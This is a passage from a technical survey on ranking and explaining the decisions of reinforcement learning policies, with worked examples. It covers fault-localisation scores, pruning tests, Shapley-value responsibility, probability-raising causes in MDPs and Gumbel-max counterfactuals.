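A policy makes some decision in every state it visits, so there is no natural comparison between runs with and without the decision. Pouget and colleagues create one by replacing decisions:

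1. The user chooses a default action, such as repeating the previous action, and a condition that decides whether a run passes or fails.

2. When the agent first reaches a state in a run, the program decides at random whether to replace the policy's action there with the default. In most of the experiments, the probability of replacement was 0.2. If the agent returns to the state later in the run, the program sticks to its choice.

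3. At the end of the run, the program labels it a pass or a fail.

4. For each state, the program counts the passing and failing runs that kept the policy's action, and the passing and failing runs that replaced it. It ignores runs that never visited the state.

5. A formula turns the four counts into a score, and the program sorts the states by score.

Where there are too many states to count separately, the program merges similar ones, for example by rounding positions and angles.

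The random replacement makes this similar to a randomised trial. Nothing that happened before the agent reached the state influences whether the program replaces the decision, so any difference in failure rates, apart from sampling error, is an effect of the replacement.

Suppose 20 runs visit a certain state, with these results:

| Action in the state | Passing runs | Failing runs |
|---|---|---|
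| Policy's action | 9 | 1 |
| Default action | 2 | 8 |

The Ochiai score divides the number of failing runs that contain the suspect by the square root of (all failing runs × all runs that contain the suspect). If the suspect is the default action, the score is

8 / √(9 × 10) = 0.84.

The Tarantula score compares the suspect's share of the failing runs, 8/9, with its share of the passing runs, 2/11:

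(8/9) / (8/9 + 2/11) = 0.83.

If the choice of action made no difference and all four counts were 5, both scores would be 0.5.

The scores depend on which action is the suspect. The definitions that Pouget and colleagues print use the policy's own action, which gives this state an Ochiai score of only 1/√(9 × 10) = 0.11, even though the policy's decision there prevents most failures. Their experiments are meant to find decisions that the policy's success depends on, which requires the default action to be the suspect. The printed definitions are better for finding faults, because they give a high score to a state where runs fail with the policy's action and pass without it.

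### Testing a ranking by pruning the policy

Checking a ranking directly requires knowing the correct one. McNamee and Chockler (2021), in *Causal policy ranking*, explain that computing it exactly is intractable for all but very simple policies. Like Pouget and colleagues, they test the ranking indirectly. They keep the policy's decisions in the highest-ranked states, replace all the others, and measure how much reward this pruned policy earns. If a few of the original decisions recover most of the reward, the ranking has probably found decisions that matter.

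Pouget and colleagues add that a pruned policy is simpler, which can make its problems easier to find. They acknowledge that they would need a user study to show whether rankings help people understand a policy, and they did not run one. Instead, they cite a large study in which even mediocre fault-localisation tools helped programmers.

They tested their rankings on MiniGrid, where an agent must find the gap in a wall, on CartPole, where it balances a pole on a moving cart, and on 23 Atari games. Computing a ranking took 10 to 36 minutes. The table shows how much of the original policy was needed to recover 90% of its reward in some of these environments, with a random ranking for comparison.

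| Environment | States kept | States kept, random ranking | Steps using the policy's action | Steps, random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid | 49% | 99% | 76% | 98% |
| CartPole | 31% | 65% | 22% | 69% |
| Pong | 21% | 79% | 42% | 78% |
| Krull | 75% | 99% | 35% | 98% |
| Space Invaders | 30% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| StarGunner | 40% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

CartPole is the clearest success. The pole is usually near the centre, but the scores are highest when it is about to fall. The policy is needed for only about a fifth of the steps.

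The Atari results are weaker than the number of states suggests. In 13 of the 17 games where the pruned policy recovered 90% of the reward, it still used the original policy's action in at least 84% of steps. In the other six games, it never recovered 90%. One reason is that the pruned policy takes the default action in any state that the ranking runs did not visit. In Boxing, 75% of the states it encountered had not been visited in those runs.

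The comparison is also biased towards the ranking, because Pouget and colleagues take the best of four formulas at every point and compare it with a single random order. Pruning also does not test each state's position in the ranking. Restoring one good decision may make performance worse, because it can lead the agent to later states where it still takes the default action.

### Decisions that matter only together

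McNamee and Chockler replace the fault-localisation score with the average effect of a single decision:

C(s, a) = V(a) − E[V(a′)].

V(a) is the expected total reward if the agent takes action a at one step in state s and follows the policy at every other step. The second term is the average over randomly chosen actions a′.

For the delivery robot, let safe arrival be worth 1 and a crash 0. The short route has an expected value of 0.86, and choosing between the two routes at random has an expected value of 0.93. Taking the short route therefore has an effect of −0.07, while the choice of speed on ice has an effect of 0. A negative effect means the policy's choice was worse than choosing at random, so this measure distinguishes harmful decisions from helpful ones.

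On twenty MiniGrid maps with lava, policies pruned using this measure performed about as well as those pruned using fault localisation. McNamee and Chockler still prefer their measure because it is more direct and easier to interpret. They call the older ranking non-causal, which is true of its formulas, but the label seems unfair given that its counts come from random interventions.

Their measure also misses something that the older method can detect. In the earlier example, the agent never brakes, and it would have to brake at least two out of three times to avoid the crash. Changing one decision never prevents the crash, so each decision has an effect of 0 under their measure. Now suppose the program replaces each decision with the default action, braking, with probability 1/2. If the program keeps the first decision, the agent crashes with probability 3/4, because it avoids the crash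 only when both of the other decisions are replaced. If the program replaces the first decision, the probability falls to 1/4. The random changes to the other decisions play the same role as the contingencies in the Halpern-Pearl definition.

Individual scores still do not show which decisions belong together. Levin and Chockler (2024), in *Clustered Policy Decision Ranking*, look for groups of states. Their program generates two sets of runs. In the first set, it replaces most decisions and, when a run still succeeds, records the ones it kept. In the second, it replaces only a few and, when a run fails, records the ones it replaced.

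The program gives each recorded state a weight that depends on the run's reward, and lowers the weights of states that appear in many of the records. It then groups states with related weights using principal component analysis, a standard technique for finding quantities that vary together. It ranks the groups by running the policy with only one group's decisions intact at a time and measuring the reward.

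In the Atari game Krull, one version of this method recovered the reward with fewer of the policy's own actions than any other ranking. Levin and Chockler infer that Krull has states that matter little individually but a great deal together. In Bowling, the groups did better than the single-state ranking, measured by the number of states restored. They did not do so everywhere, and Levin and Chockler recommend trying several techniques.

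These groups are not causes in the Halpern-Pearl sense. The user sets their size in advance, so a group may contain states that contribute nothing, which AC3 would rule out.

### Learning a simpler causal model

Replacing an action with a default can be a drastic change, especially for a robot whose actions are forces or pressures. In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) instead add a small random shift to every action and observe the total reward.

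They use the results to train a two-variable causal model. Z summarises the states and actions of a run, and Y is the total reward, modelled as a linear function of Z plus noise. One learned function computes Z from the run, and another converts the shifts in the actions into a change in Z. Training adjusts both functions until the small model responds to the shifts almost as the full system does.

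Kekić and colleagues keep the result readable by building each function as a sum of contributions, one for each variable at each time step. They can then plot which values at which times go with high or low reward.

The method was tested on a pendulum that a policy must swing upright and hold there. One policy did better when swinging clockwise than anticlockwise, although the task is symmetrical. For another policy, the model indicated that more negative torque would help, particularly towards the end. The reason was visible in the recorded runs, where the policy often let the pendulum tip over in the positive direction and then needed a full rotation to recover.

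In a simulation of robot table tennis, low rewards were associated with swinging the arm forward too early, and with balls that bounced close to the net or travelled towards the outer edge of the table. The positions of 400 missed balls fitted this pattern.

The findings about the arm and the ball have different uses, because the policy could correct a premature swing, but where the ball bounces is part of the situation it faces. Kekić and colleagues shifted only the actions, so the function that describes the effect of those shifts is the better guide to what the policy should change. Small shifts show only the effects of similar actions, so they may miss a mistake that only a very different action would correct.

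Kekić and colleagues prove that the summary Z is unique, apart from its scale and zero point, if the small model matches the full one exactly and the full model meets certain conditions. Their program found the known solution in ten artificial systems. A real task may have no exact match, so the proof does not guarantee that the program's explanation of it is the only one.

### Important decisions and wrong decisions

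A decision can be important without being wrong. In CartPole, Pouget and colleagues compared a good policy with one whose training they had stopped early. The two policies chose the same action in 80% of the top-ranked tenth of states and in about 64% of all states. The weaker policy had learned most of the important decisions, and the two differed mainly in lower-ranked states. An engineer who checked only the top-ranked states would miss many of those differences.

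One way to find wrong decisions is to compare the policy with a better one. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026) does this with a system called REGUARD, applied to three learned controllers. Pensieve chooses the quality of streamed video, Sage controls how fast a computer sends data, and Park assigns jobs to servers.

REGUARD searches for network conditions in which a reference policy, such as the best of several standard algorithms, outperforms the controller by the widest margin. This excludes conditions so bad that every policy does poorly. In the conditions it found, the controllers lost 43% to 64% of the achievable performance.

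The system then flags risky states in these runs and labels the controller's action as too aggressive or too cautious. It uses many such labels to learn simple rules for correcting the controller. In one set of runs, Park sent 97.3% of small jobs to slow servers. The reference policy sent 81.1% of the same jobs to fast servers that were idle. A rule therefore flags cases where a small job arrives while a certain slow server is backed up and a fast one has room.

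The first set of rules closed 79% to 85% of the performance gap without reducing performance under normal conditions. This is good evidence that the corrected decisions, taken together, contributed to the losses, but it doesn't show that the decision in each flagged state did.

Hè and colleagues write that REGUARD flags a state only if the reference does better from that state. But their printed formula checks only whether the reference did much better over the whole run. Taken literally, it would flag every state in a bad run, including those where the controller acted sensibly.

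### How the scores depend on the test

A score compares the policy's action with the default, so changing the default can change the ranking. Suppose a policy accelerates towards a wall, and the default is to keep going at the same speed. If the car crashes either way, accelerating looks harmless, even though braking would have prevented the crash.

Pouget and colleagues repeated their experiments with a random action as the default. The share of steps that needed the original policy rose from 22% to 61% in CartPole and from 42% to 96% in Pong, but fell from 97% to 71% in Phoenix. They say the choice of default does not affect their conclusions, because the difference was small in most games. That is reasonable for their claim that the ranking beats a random ranking, but less convincing as a reason to trust a list of important decisions from a single default.

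The choice of formula also matters. Suppose the delivery robot makes 2,000 runs in which the program has a 1/2 probability of replacing each decision with its default. The defaults are the long route and low speed, and crashes occur exactly as often as their probabilities predict. To look for faults, we treat the policy's own action as the possible fault.

| Policy's decision | Crashes when kept | Crashes when replaced | Ochiai | Tarantula |
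|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 100 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Full speed on ice | 30 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Full speed in a busy bay | 25 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Full speed in a dark bay | 15 of 150 | 0 of 150 | 0.32 | 0.68 |

Ochiai ranks full speed on ice first because the robot crashes so often there, although low speed is no safer. Tarantula correctly gives this decision the neutral score of 0.5.

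How often the agent visits a state also affects the scores. Wong-II, another of the four formulas, subtracts the number of passing runs that contain the suspect from the number of failing ones, so doubling the number of visits doubles the score. Ochiai and Tarantula do not have this problem, but they can give a rarely visited state a perfect score of 1 from only two runs, one where the policy's action fails and one where the default passes. A state that no run visits gets the lowest possible score, however dangerous it is.

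### Reward, safety and the single crash

Most of these experiments measure reward or performance and do not check a safety property, though the method would allow it. Pouget and colleagues suggest that someone testing a car could count a run as failed if the car crashed, with driving straight ahead as the default action. Their CartPole condition is similar, since a run fails if the pole falls or the cart goes out of bounds. But they still judged the pruned policies by reward, and a ranking that preserves reward may not preserve safety.

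In *Test Where Decisions Matter*, Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024) rank states by how much the choice of action affects safety. For each action in a state, a model checker calculates the probability of staying safe if the best possible decisions follow. The state's rank is the difference between the highest and lowest of these probabilities, so it doesn't depend on a default action or on how often the agent visits the state.

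Their program then looks up what the policy does in the highest-ranked states, removes the other actions there from the model and recalculates the ranks. For the delivery robot, the choice of route starts with a rank of 0.06, because the robot could still drive slowly in the bay. Once the program finds that the policy drives at full speed in busy and dark bays, the rank rises to 0.14.

In a grid with 196 states, 33 queries to the policy were enough to classify every state as safe or unsafe. In a drone model with 25,517 states, the method found unsafe behaviour even in policies designed to be safe. At the highest noise level, the policy behaved unsafely in 775 states from which it could have stayed safe. However, the method needs an explicit MDP, which the sampling methods were meant to avoid.

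Even a perfect safety ranking describes only general causation, so it would not explain a particular crash. After a crash on the ice, the robot's owner would find the decision to go at full speed in a busy bay near the top of the Tarantula list, even though the robot never entered a busy bay on that run. Elimelech and colleagues instead explain a single crash by making random changes to its scene.

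Leaving out the states that the run did not visit would help, but an action that is usually right can still cause a crash. Suppose the policy's action in the 20-run example was to swerve around an obstacle. Swerving led to failure in one of ten runs and driving straight led to failure in eight of ten, so the ranking correctly treats the swerve as a valuable decision. In the one run where swerving failed, the car may have hit a wall when it would have passed the obstacle safely by going straight. The swerve would then be a but-for cause of that crash.

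## The case for other measures of responsibility

Some researchers study what was responsible for a failure without using the Halpern-Pearl definition. They either look for states that make failure more probable, or treat states or agents as players in a game and divide the responsibility among them.

### States that raise the probability of failure

*Foundations of Probability-Raising Causality in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Piribauer and Ziemek, 2022) applies an old idea from philosophy, that a cause comes before its effect and makes it more probable, to sets of states in an MDP. Its conditions must hold under every scheduler, meaning any rule for choosing actions, including rules that remember the past or choose at random.

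Let C be a set of states in which the failure has not yet happened. C is a global cause if, under every scheduler that can reach C,

P(failure | the run reaches C) > P(failure).

C is a strict cause if each state c in C passes the test separately, under every scheduler that can reach c before the rest of C:

P(failure | c is the first state of C that the run reaches) > P(failure).

Every strict cause is a global cause, but not every global cause is strict. Unlike Fenton-Glynn's definition, neither condition refers to a particular run or holds a contingency fixed.

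Under the delivery robot's policy, the overall crash probability is 0.14. It rises to 0.3 once the robot is in an icy bay, so the icy state is a strict cause. It is 0.1 in a busy or dark bay, so neither of those states is a cause. The icy and busy states together have a crash probability of 0.11/0.7, or about 0.16. This is above 0.14, so the pair is a global cause. It is not a strict cause, because the crash probability in the busy state alone is below 0.14.

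The icy state is still a cause when all schedulers count, since no scheduler raises the robot's overall crash probability above 0.14. In other MDPs the requirement is harder to meet. Baier and colleagues give an example in which the agent first chooses between two actions. The first always leads to failure. The second leads with probability 1/2 to a state c, from which failure has probability 1/2, and otherwise to safety. An agent that always takes the second action fails with probability 1/4 overall and 1/2 after reaching c, so c seems to be a cause. But an agent that tosses a fair coin between the two actions fails with probability 5/8 overall, more than the 1/2 after reaching c, so c is not a cause when all schedulers count. An analyst can avoid this by considering only a restricted class of schedulers, or only the learned policy.

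The strict condition is easy to check. To test a state c, a program first calculates the lowest probability of failure from c. It then calculates the highest probability of failure from the start, assuming that c leads to failure with only that lowest probability. If the second number is smaller than the first, c is a cause, and if it is larger, c is not. A tie needs one more check. The numbers are 0.3 and 0.14 for the icy bay and 0 and 0.09 for the busy bay, so only the icy bay is a cause. The busy bay's first number is 0 because the robot could drive slowly there.

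This test takes polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. If a cause exists, then a cause with only one state also exists, so a program can also quickly check whether there is any cause. Checking the global condition is in co-NP for MDPs and takes polynomial time for Markov chains.

A model may have many causes of failure, which Baier and colleagues compare using measures from statistics. Recall is the share of failures that the cause precedes, precision is the probability that failure follows the cause, and the f-score combines the two. For the robot's policy, the icy state has a recall of 43%, a precision of 30% and an f-score of 0.35. Adding the busy state raises recall to 79% but lowers precision to 16% and the f-score to 0.26. A program can find the strict cause with the highest recall in polynomial time, but finding the best global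 cause is NP-hard.

The analysis so far assigns blame to states, which can miss the decision that matters for a learned agent. The robot's policy always takes the short route, so the state just after that choice has the same crash probability as the start, 0.14, and cannot be a cause. Baier and colleagues therefore describe a way to test actions using two copies of the MDP. In a given state, the agent must take the suspected action in the first copy and a different action in the second. A new starting state leads to each copy with probability 1/2, and the test checks whether entering the first copy raises the probability of failure.

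This test classifies the robot's actions correctly. The short route is a cause, and so is full speed in a busy bay, but full speed on ice is not. However, the agent may act differently in the two copies afterwards, so an action passes only if even the best behaviour after it is riskier than the worst behaviour after the alternatives. If the long route had a crash probability of 0.10, the short route would fail the test, because its crash probability ranges from 0.06 to 0.14 depending on speed. The test also requires that the agent never return to the state in question.

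### Sharing responsibility among the states of a run

Probability raising describes what tends to cause failures. To explain one bad run, several researchers have turned to the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort. Suppose n players join a group one at a time in a random order. A player's Shapley value is the average amount by which the group's result improves when that player joins. If v(G) is the result that a group G can achieve, player i's value is

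Σ |G|! (n − |G| − 1)! / n! × (v(G with i) − v(G)),

summed over all groups G that do not contain i.

*Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems* (Baier, Klüppelholz and Lehmann, 2024) applies the Shapley value to verification. The players are states, or groups of states, and v(G) is 1 if the states in G can guarantee safety by choosing their next steps well, and 0 otherwise. Forward responsibility considers everything the system could do. In the paper's example, three people control the switches outside a railway station where one platform is closed. Alice can keep trains away from that platform by herself, but Bob and Charlie can do so only together. Alice's responsibility is 2/3, and Bob and Charlie have 1/6 each.

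Backward responsibility starts from a given bad run. At states on the run that are outside G, the agent must repeat what it did, and at those in G it may choose again.

Suppose a car starts in state A, where it can drive on to a junction, B, or turn into a side street, C. It can stop or crash in either place. In the bad run, it drives from A to B and crashes. We free the states one at a time and note which one first makes it possible to guarantee safety. We assume for now that the car crashes in the side street unless C is free.

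| Order in which the states become free | State that first makes safety possible |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | B |
| B, C, A | B |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | B |

B is pivotal in four of the six orders, so its responsibility is 2/3. A and C are each pivotal in only one order, because the detour through the side street requires both, so each has a responsibility of 1/6.

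The assumption about the side street makes this the pessimistic version. In the optimistic version, states that are not on the bad run do whatever is safest. The car would then stop in the side street, so freeing either A or B alone would prevent the crash. A and B get 1/2 each, and C gets 0. For safety properties, the optimistic version gives all responsible states the same value, so it only shows which states are responsible. Baier and colleagues find the pessimistic version more interesting for this reason, although it is harder to compute. For a learned agent, neither assumption is strictly necessary, since one can look up what the policy would do in the side street.

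The models in this approach have no probabilities, so for the robot we must treat chance as an opponent. After a crash on the ice, the choice of route has responsibility 1 and speed has 0, because the opponent can make the robot crash on ice at either speed. After a crash in a busy bay, each has 1/2. These responsibility values fit the individual crashes better than any ranking over many runs could. But if slowing down on ice reduced the crash probability from 0.3 to 0.001, speed would still get 0, because slowing down would not guarantee safety.

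Baier and colleagues can also group states to assign responsibility to program modules, particular values of variables or actions. Grouping changes the responsibility values. If A and C belong to the same module, that module and B can each prevent the crash alone. The module and B then have responsibility 1/2 each, whereas A and C had 1/3 in total as separate players.

### Beyond safety properties

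Some requirements are met only if something good happens. A robot may have to reach its destination eventually, which is a reachability objective, or return to its charger again and again, which is a Büchi objective. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (Baier, Klatt and colleagues, 2025) extends backward responsibility to both, and to a more general class called parity objectives.

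In the optimistic version, reachability behaves like safety, in that every responsible state could have put things right alone and all have equal values. With a Büchi objective, the system may have to leave the bad run at several places to enter a good loop, so a state may matter only in combination with others and the values can differ. Deciding whether a state has any responsibility still takes only polynomial time, but no polynomial-time algorithm is known for computing its exact value. In the pessimistic version, even deciding whether a state has any responsibility is NP-complete for all of these objectives, and computing the values is as hard as counting the solutions to an NP problem.

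Trying every group of states is practical for up to about 30 players. Baier and colleagues handle larger models by starting with all states in one block, which they treat as a single player. Their program splits any block that can make the difference between success and failure, and stops when every such block contains only one state. They prove that all states in the remaining blocks have no responsibility. The table gives running times for some of their test models, with a limit of 60 seconds.

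| Model | States | Players | Responsible players | Time without splitting blocks | Time with splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dining philosophers | 36 | 22 | 22 | 0.7 s | 0.9 s |
| Railway station | 84 | 27 | 24 | 26 s | 7.7 s |
| Generals coordinating an attack | 60 | 38 | 20 | over 60 s | 1.0 s |
| Medical laboratory | 1,715,201 | 53 | 2 | over 60 s | 23 s |
| Artificial reachability model | 999,002 | 332,999 | 1 | over 60 s | 1.7 s |
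| Artificial Büchi model | 999,999 | 857,136 | 4 | over 60 s | 3.0 s |

The method works best when few states matter. It also depends on choosing the right state to split off. When the program chose at random, it ran out of time on every model. All but one of the better rules for choosing a state failed on two artificial models with only 41 states. None of the models contains a learned policy.

In the medical laboratory, ten centrifuges sort samples into clean and infected, and the model sometimes reported too many clean ones. The program gave Centrifuge 5 and the scheduler a responsibility of 1/2 each. The code for Centrifuge 5 contained an error, a "less than or equal" sign in place of an equals sign, which could end the analysis too early. The scheduler had no error, but it shared the responsibility because it could have kept samples away from the faulty machine. Backward responsibility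 measures the power to prevent a failure, so a developer still has to find out which of the responsible components is wrong.

### The objection to counting only the smallest set

Baier and colleagues object that the Chockler-Halpern degree depends only on the size of the smallest set of changes, so a state with a single set of size 3 ranks above a state with hundreds of sets of size 4.

Suppose a crash would not have happened if decisions X and Y had both been different, or if decision T and any two of ten others had been. Preventing the crash by changing X requires changing one other decision, so X's degree of responsibility is 1/2. Preventing it by changing T requires changing two others, so T's degree is 1/3, even though any of 45 pairs would work. The Shapley values are 0.17 for X and 0.49 for T.

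Baier and colleagues write that the Shapley value ensures a higher score for the state that belongs to hundreds of sets. This claim is too strong if we count only sets with no superfluous members. Suppose one way to prevent the crash is to change three particular decisions, and another is to change T, two other particular decisions and any one of 200 further decisions. T then belongs to 200 sets of four, but they all require the same two other decisions. Its Shapley value is about 1/6, very slightly lower than that of each decision in the single set of three.

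Defenders of the Chockler-Halpern degree can reply that it measures something different, namely how close this event was to being decisive. X was one change away and T was two. T would be no closer if more pairs of changes could make it decisive, so on this view there is nothing wrong with ignoring the other 44 pairs.

The Shapley value also has a drawback that the older measure avoids. A player's value shrinks when others are responsible too, because the values are shares that add up to 1 whenever the players could have prevented the failure.

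| Case | Chockler-Halpern degree | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Agent never brakes, and two of three brakings were needed | 1/2 for each omission | 1/3 for each omission |
| Agent brakes once | 1 for each remaining omission | 1/2 for each remaining omission |
| Candidate wins 6 to 5 | 1 for each of her voters | 1/6 for each of her voters |
| Candidate wins 11 to 0 | 1/6 for each voter | 1/11 for each voter |

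If an agent had fifty chances to prevent a crash and any one of them would have been enough, each missed chance is a but-for cause with degree of responsibility 1, but its Shapley value is only 0.02. Someone looking for the fault could easily misread that value as meaning the decision hardly mattered. The Shapley value also averages over every order in which the decisions could become free, regardless of how plausible each combination is.

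The better measure therefore depends on what the engineer wants to know. The Chockler-Halpern degree is more useful for finding decisions that, if changed alone or with few others, would have prevented this crash. The Shapley value is more useful for finding decisions that, if changed, would have helped prevent it in many different combinations, provided that there are few enough players to compute it and that the shares are not compared across crashes.

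### Responsibility of agents

When several vehicles or robots are involved in a safety violation, people often want to know which is to blame. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) defines three kinds of responsibility for a group of agents. Each requires the group to be minimal, meaning that no smaller group within it meets the definition.

- Forward responsibility means that the group could have guaranteed from the start that the outcome would not happen.
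- Strategic backward responsibility means that, at some point in the actual run, the group could still have guaranteed this, given what its members knew.
- Causal backward responsibility means that the group could have avoided the outcome by acting differently while the other agents kept their strategies and chance events turned out as they did.

Each individual's share of responsibility is again a Shapley value. In Chockler and Halpern's example of ten marksmen, forward and strategic responsibility match the degree of blame, and causal responsibility matches the degree of responsibility.

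The two approaches give different results for Suzy and Billy. Baier and colleagues prove that their measure of causal responsibility corresponds exactly to but-for causes. Only Suzy and Billy together could have saved the bottle, so each has a share of 1/2. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, only Suzy caused the bottle to break, because the definition holds fixed that Billy's rock missed. Baier and colleagues object that a rock's failure to hit is not something an agent chose. They add that if two assassins shot a person at the same moment, we would hold both responsible, whichever bullet arrived first.

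That may be right for moral and legal responsibility, where intentions count. It is less convincing as an account of what happened, since only one bullet killed the victim. This approach would not help an engineer find out which of two faulty controllers caused a particular crash.

In *Who is Responsible?*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compare what agents did with what a safe policy, one that minimises the probability of a violation, would have done. They start from a multi-agent MDP, in which the next state depends on every agent's action, and one recorded run that ended in a violation.

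1. For each step of the run and each group of agents, the program returns to the recorded state.

2. The agents in the group take the safe policy's actions at that step, and the others repeat their recorded actions.

3. From the next step on, all agents follow the safe policy. The program calculates the remaining probability of a violation.

4. It adds these probabilities over all steps, divides the improvement among the agents by the Shapley value, and scales the shares so that they add up to 1.

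They tested this on three types of crash from US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration records, rebuilt in the driving simulator CARLA. In the first, a car hits a pedestrian while another car drives alongside. The car that hits the pedestrian has a share of 1 and the other car has 0. In the second, a car making a U-turn collides with a motorcycle while a third vehicle drives nearby. The car and the motorcycle have 0.5 each and the third vehicle has 0. In the third, a car leaving a petrol station hits a lorry as it merges onto a highway, and the car has a share of 1. The calculations took between 1.6 and 88 seconds.

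The first and third results are what most people would expect. The second is more debatable, because the motorcycle was only staying in its lane. It shares the responsibility because it could also have stopped in time. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out traffic law and convention. The tests were also small, with at most twelve positions on each road. Every action always succeeded, so the tests did not cover how the method handles chance.

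To save time when there are many agents, Niu and colleagues first pick out those that could have noticeably reduced the risk by changing one action while everyone else acted as recorded. This shortcut would miss over-determined failures. If two cars both had to brake to avoid a pile-up, neither could have reduced the risk alone, so the shortcut would leave out both.

With only one agent, the final score is always 1 if the agent could have reduced the risk at all, so the designers learn nothing new from it. The figures for the separate steps are more useful. After the robot's crash on the ice, replacing the short route with the long one lowers the risk from 0.06 to 0, while replacing full speed on the ice does not change the risk. The calculation therefore identifies the choice of the short route as the responsible decision, although Niu and colleagues add up the steps and report only the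 agents' totals.

Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, take the agents' strategies as their starting point instead of a recorded run. In their example, two cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes. If the first car had braked, it would have failed to stop with probability 0.2, and the second with probability 0.6. To find what a group contributes, they keep the strategies of its members and let everyone else act so as to minimise the probability of a crash:

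- If both cars keep their strategies, the probability is 1.
- If only the first keeps its strategy, the second brakes and the probability is 0.6.
- If only the second keeps its strategy, the first brakes and the probability is 0.2.
- If neither does, both brake and the probability is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.

The first car's responsibility is ½ (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ (1 − 0.2) = 0.64, and the second car's is ½ (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ (1 − 0.6) = 0.24. The first car has more because its brakes would have been more likely to work. The values add up to 0.88, the part of the risk that the cars could have avoided. If both cars had braked and crashed anyway, neither would have had any responsibility. Computing the values takes only polynomial memory, but it may take a long time.

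Mu and Najib also state, incorrectly, that an agent's responsibility can't fall when the outcome becomes broader, as long as the broader outcome is avoidable. Suppose two cars collide whenever the second fails to brake, and the collision is serious only if the first also fails to brake. If neither brakes, the first car's responsibility is 1/2 for a serious collision but 0 for a collision of any kind, which it could not have prevented. The measure seems reasonable here, but its result depends on how the safety property describes the failure.

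The players in Mu and Najib's formula are agents, but they could also be the decisions of a single policy. For the delivery robot, the choice of route would then have a responsibility of 0.10, full speed in a busy bay 0.025, full speed in a dark bay 0.015 and full speed on ice 0. These values add up to the policy's crash probability of 0.14, so they divide the avoidable risk among the decisions, and calculating them requires neither a default action nor a simulator. But like any ranking over many runs, they would be the same after every crash.

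## What would have happened when chance is involved

To find out whether a decision caused a particular crash, an investigator needs to know what would have happened on the same run, with the same luck, if the agent had decided differently. In a deterministic world, the investigator can rerun the case with a different decision and see. When chance is involved, even a complete and correct MDP may not be enough to answer the question. It gives the probability of each outcome under each action, but not which outcome of one action would go with which outcome of another under the same luck.

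Suppose a car approaches an obstacle. It crashes with probability 0.5 if it does not brake and 0.2 if it does. On one run it did not brake, and it crashed. How likely is it that braking would have prevented the crash?

### Why the answer lies between 0.6 and 1

Let a be the probability that the car would crash whether or not it braked. The probability that it would crash only if it didn't brake is then 0.5 − a, and the probability that it would crash only if it braked is 0.2 − a. The probability that it would be safe either way is 0.3 + a.

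The car did crash without braking, which has a total probability of 0.5. The part of this in which braking would have saved it is 0.5 − a, so the chance that braking would have saved it is

(0.5 − a) / 0.5 = 1 − 2a.

None of the probabilities can be negative, so a lies between 0 and 0.2, and the answer lies between 0.6 and 1.

| Assumption about luck | Crash either way | Crash only without braking | Crash only with braking | Safe either way | Chance that braking would have saved the car |
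|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared as far as possible | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| The two outcomes are independent | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| The two crashes never coincide | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 |

Every row fits the MDP. Picking one means adopting a noise model, an assumption about which outcome each untaken action would have had under the same luck. No experiment can show which row is right, because a car can't both brake and not brake under the same luck. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) shows that this problem remains even when the MDP is fully specified, because several noise models can reproduce all its probabilities and still give different answers about what would have happened.

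If the action taken leads to a crash with probability p and the alternative with probability q, the same argument gives a lower bound of (p − q)/p, or 0 if that is negative, and an upper bound of (1 − q)/p, capped at 1. The delivery robot's long route never leads to a crash, so q is 0 and both bounds are 1. Its choice of the short route was therefore a cause of the crash under every noise model.

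### The Gumbel-max model

When there are only two outcomes, people often assume monotonicity, which here means that if braking makes crashes less likely overall, it never causes a crash the car would otherwise have avoided. The probability that the car crashes only if it brakes is then 0, and the answer is 0.6. Joe's degree of blame of 1/3 for his neighbour's cold rested on the same kind of assumption, that spraying never prevents a cold.

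An MDP usually has more than two possible next states. For this case Oberst and Sontag propose a noise model based on the Gumbel-max trick, a standard way of drawing one item from a list of probabilities:

1. For every possible next state, draw a random number g from the Gumbel distribution. A program can compute it as −log(−log u), where u is a random number between 0 and 1.
2. To each g, add the logarithm of that state's probability under the chosen action.
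3. The state with the highest total is the next state.

Over many draws, each state comes up as often as the MDP requires. The noise model adds the assumption that the values of g are the same whichever action the agent takes.

The values of g are unknown after a run, but the state the agent reached must have had the highest total. The program therefore draws many sets of values and discards those in which another state has the highest total. It applies the remaining sets to the alternative action and counts how often each next state occurs. It does this for every step of the run, using the values inferred for that step even if the changed run has reached a different state by then.

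For the car, let D be the g of the crash minus the g of the safe outcome. Without braking, the two outcomes have equal probabilities, so the car crashes if D > 0. With braking, it crashes if log 0.2 plus the crash's g exceeds log 0.8 plus the safe outcome's g, that is, if D > log 4. The probability that D exceeds a number t is 1/(1 + eᵗ), so the crash probabilities are 1/2 without braking and 1/5 with it, as in the MDP. Any D above log 4 is also above 0, so whenever the car would crash with braking, it would also crash without. The probability that it would crash whether or not it braked is therefore 0.2, and if it crashed without braking, the chance that braking would have saved it is (0.5 − 0.2)/0.5 = 0.6.

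Oberst and Sontag chose this model because it satisfies a condition they call counterfactual stability. Suppose an action led to state i. Another action could have led to a different state j only if the ratio of j's probability to i's is higher under that action than under the one taken.

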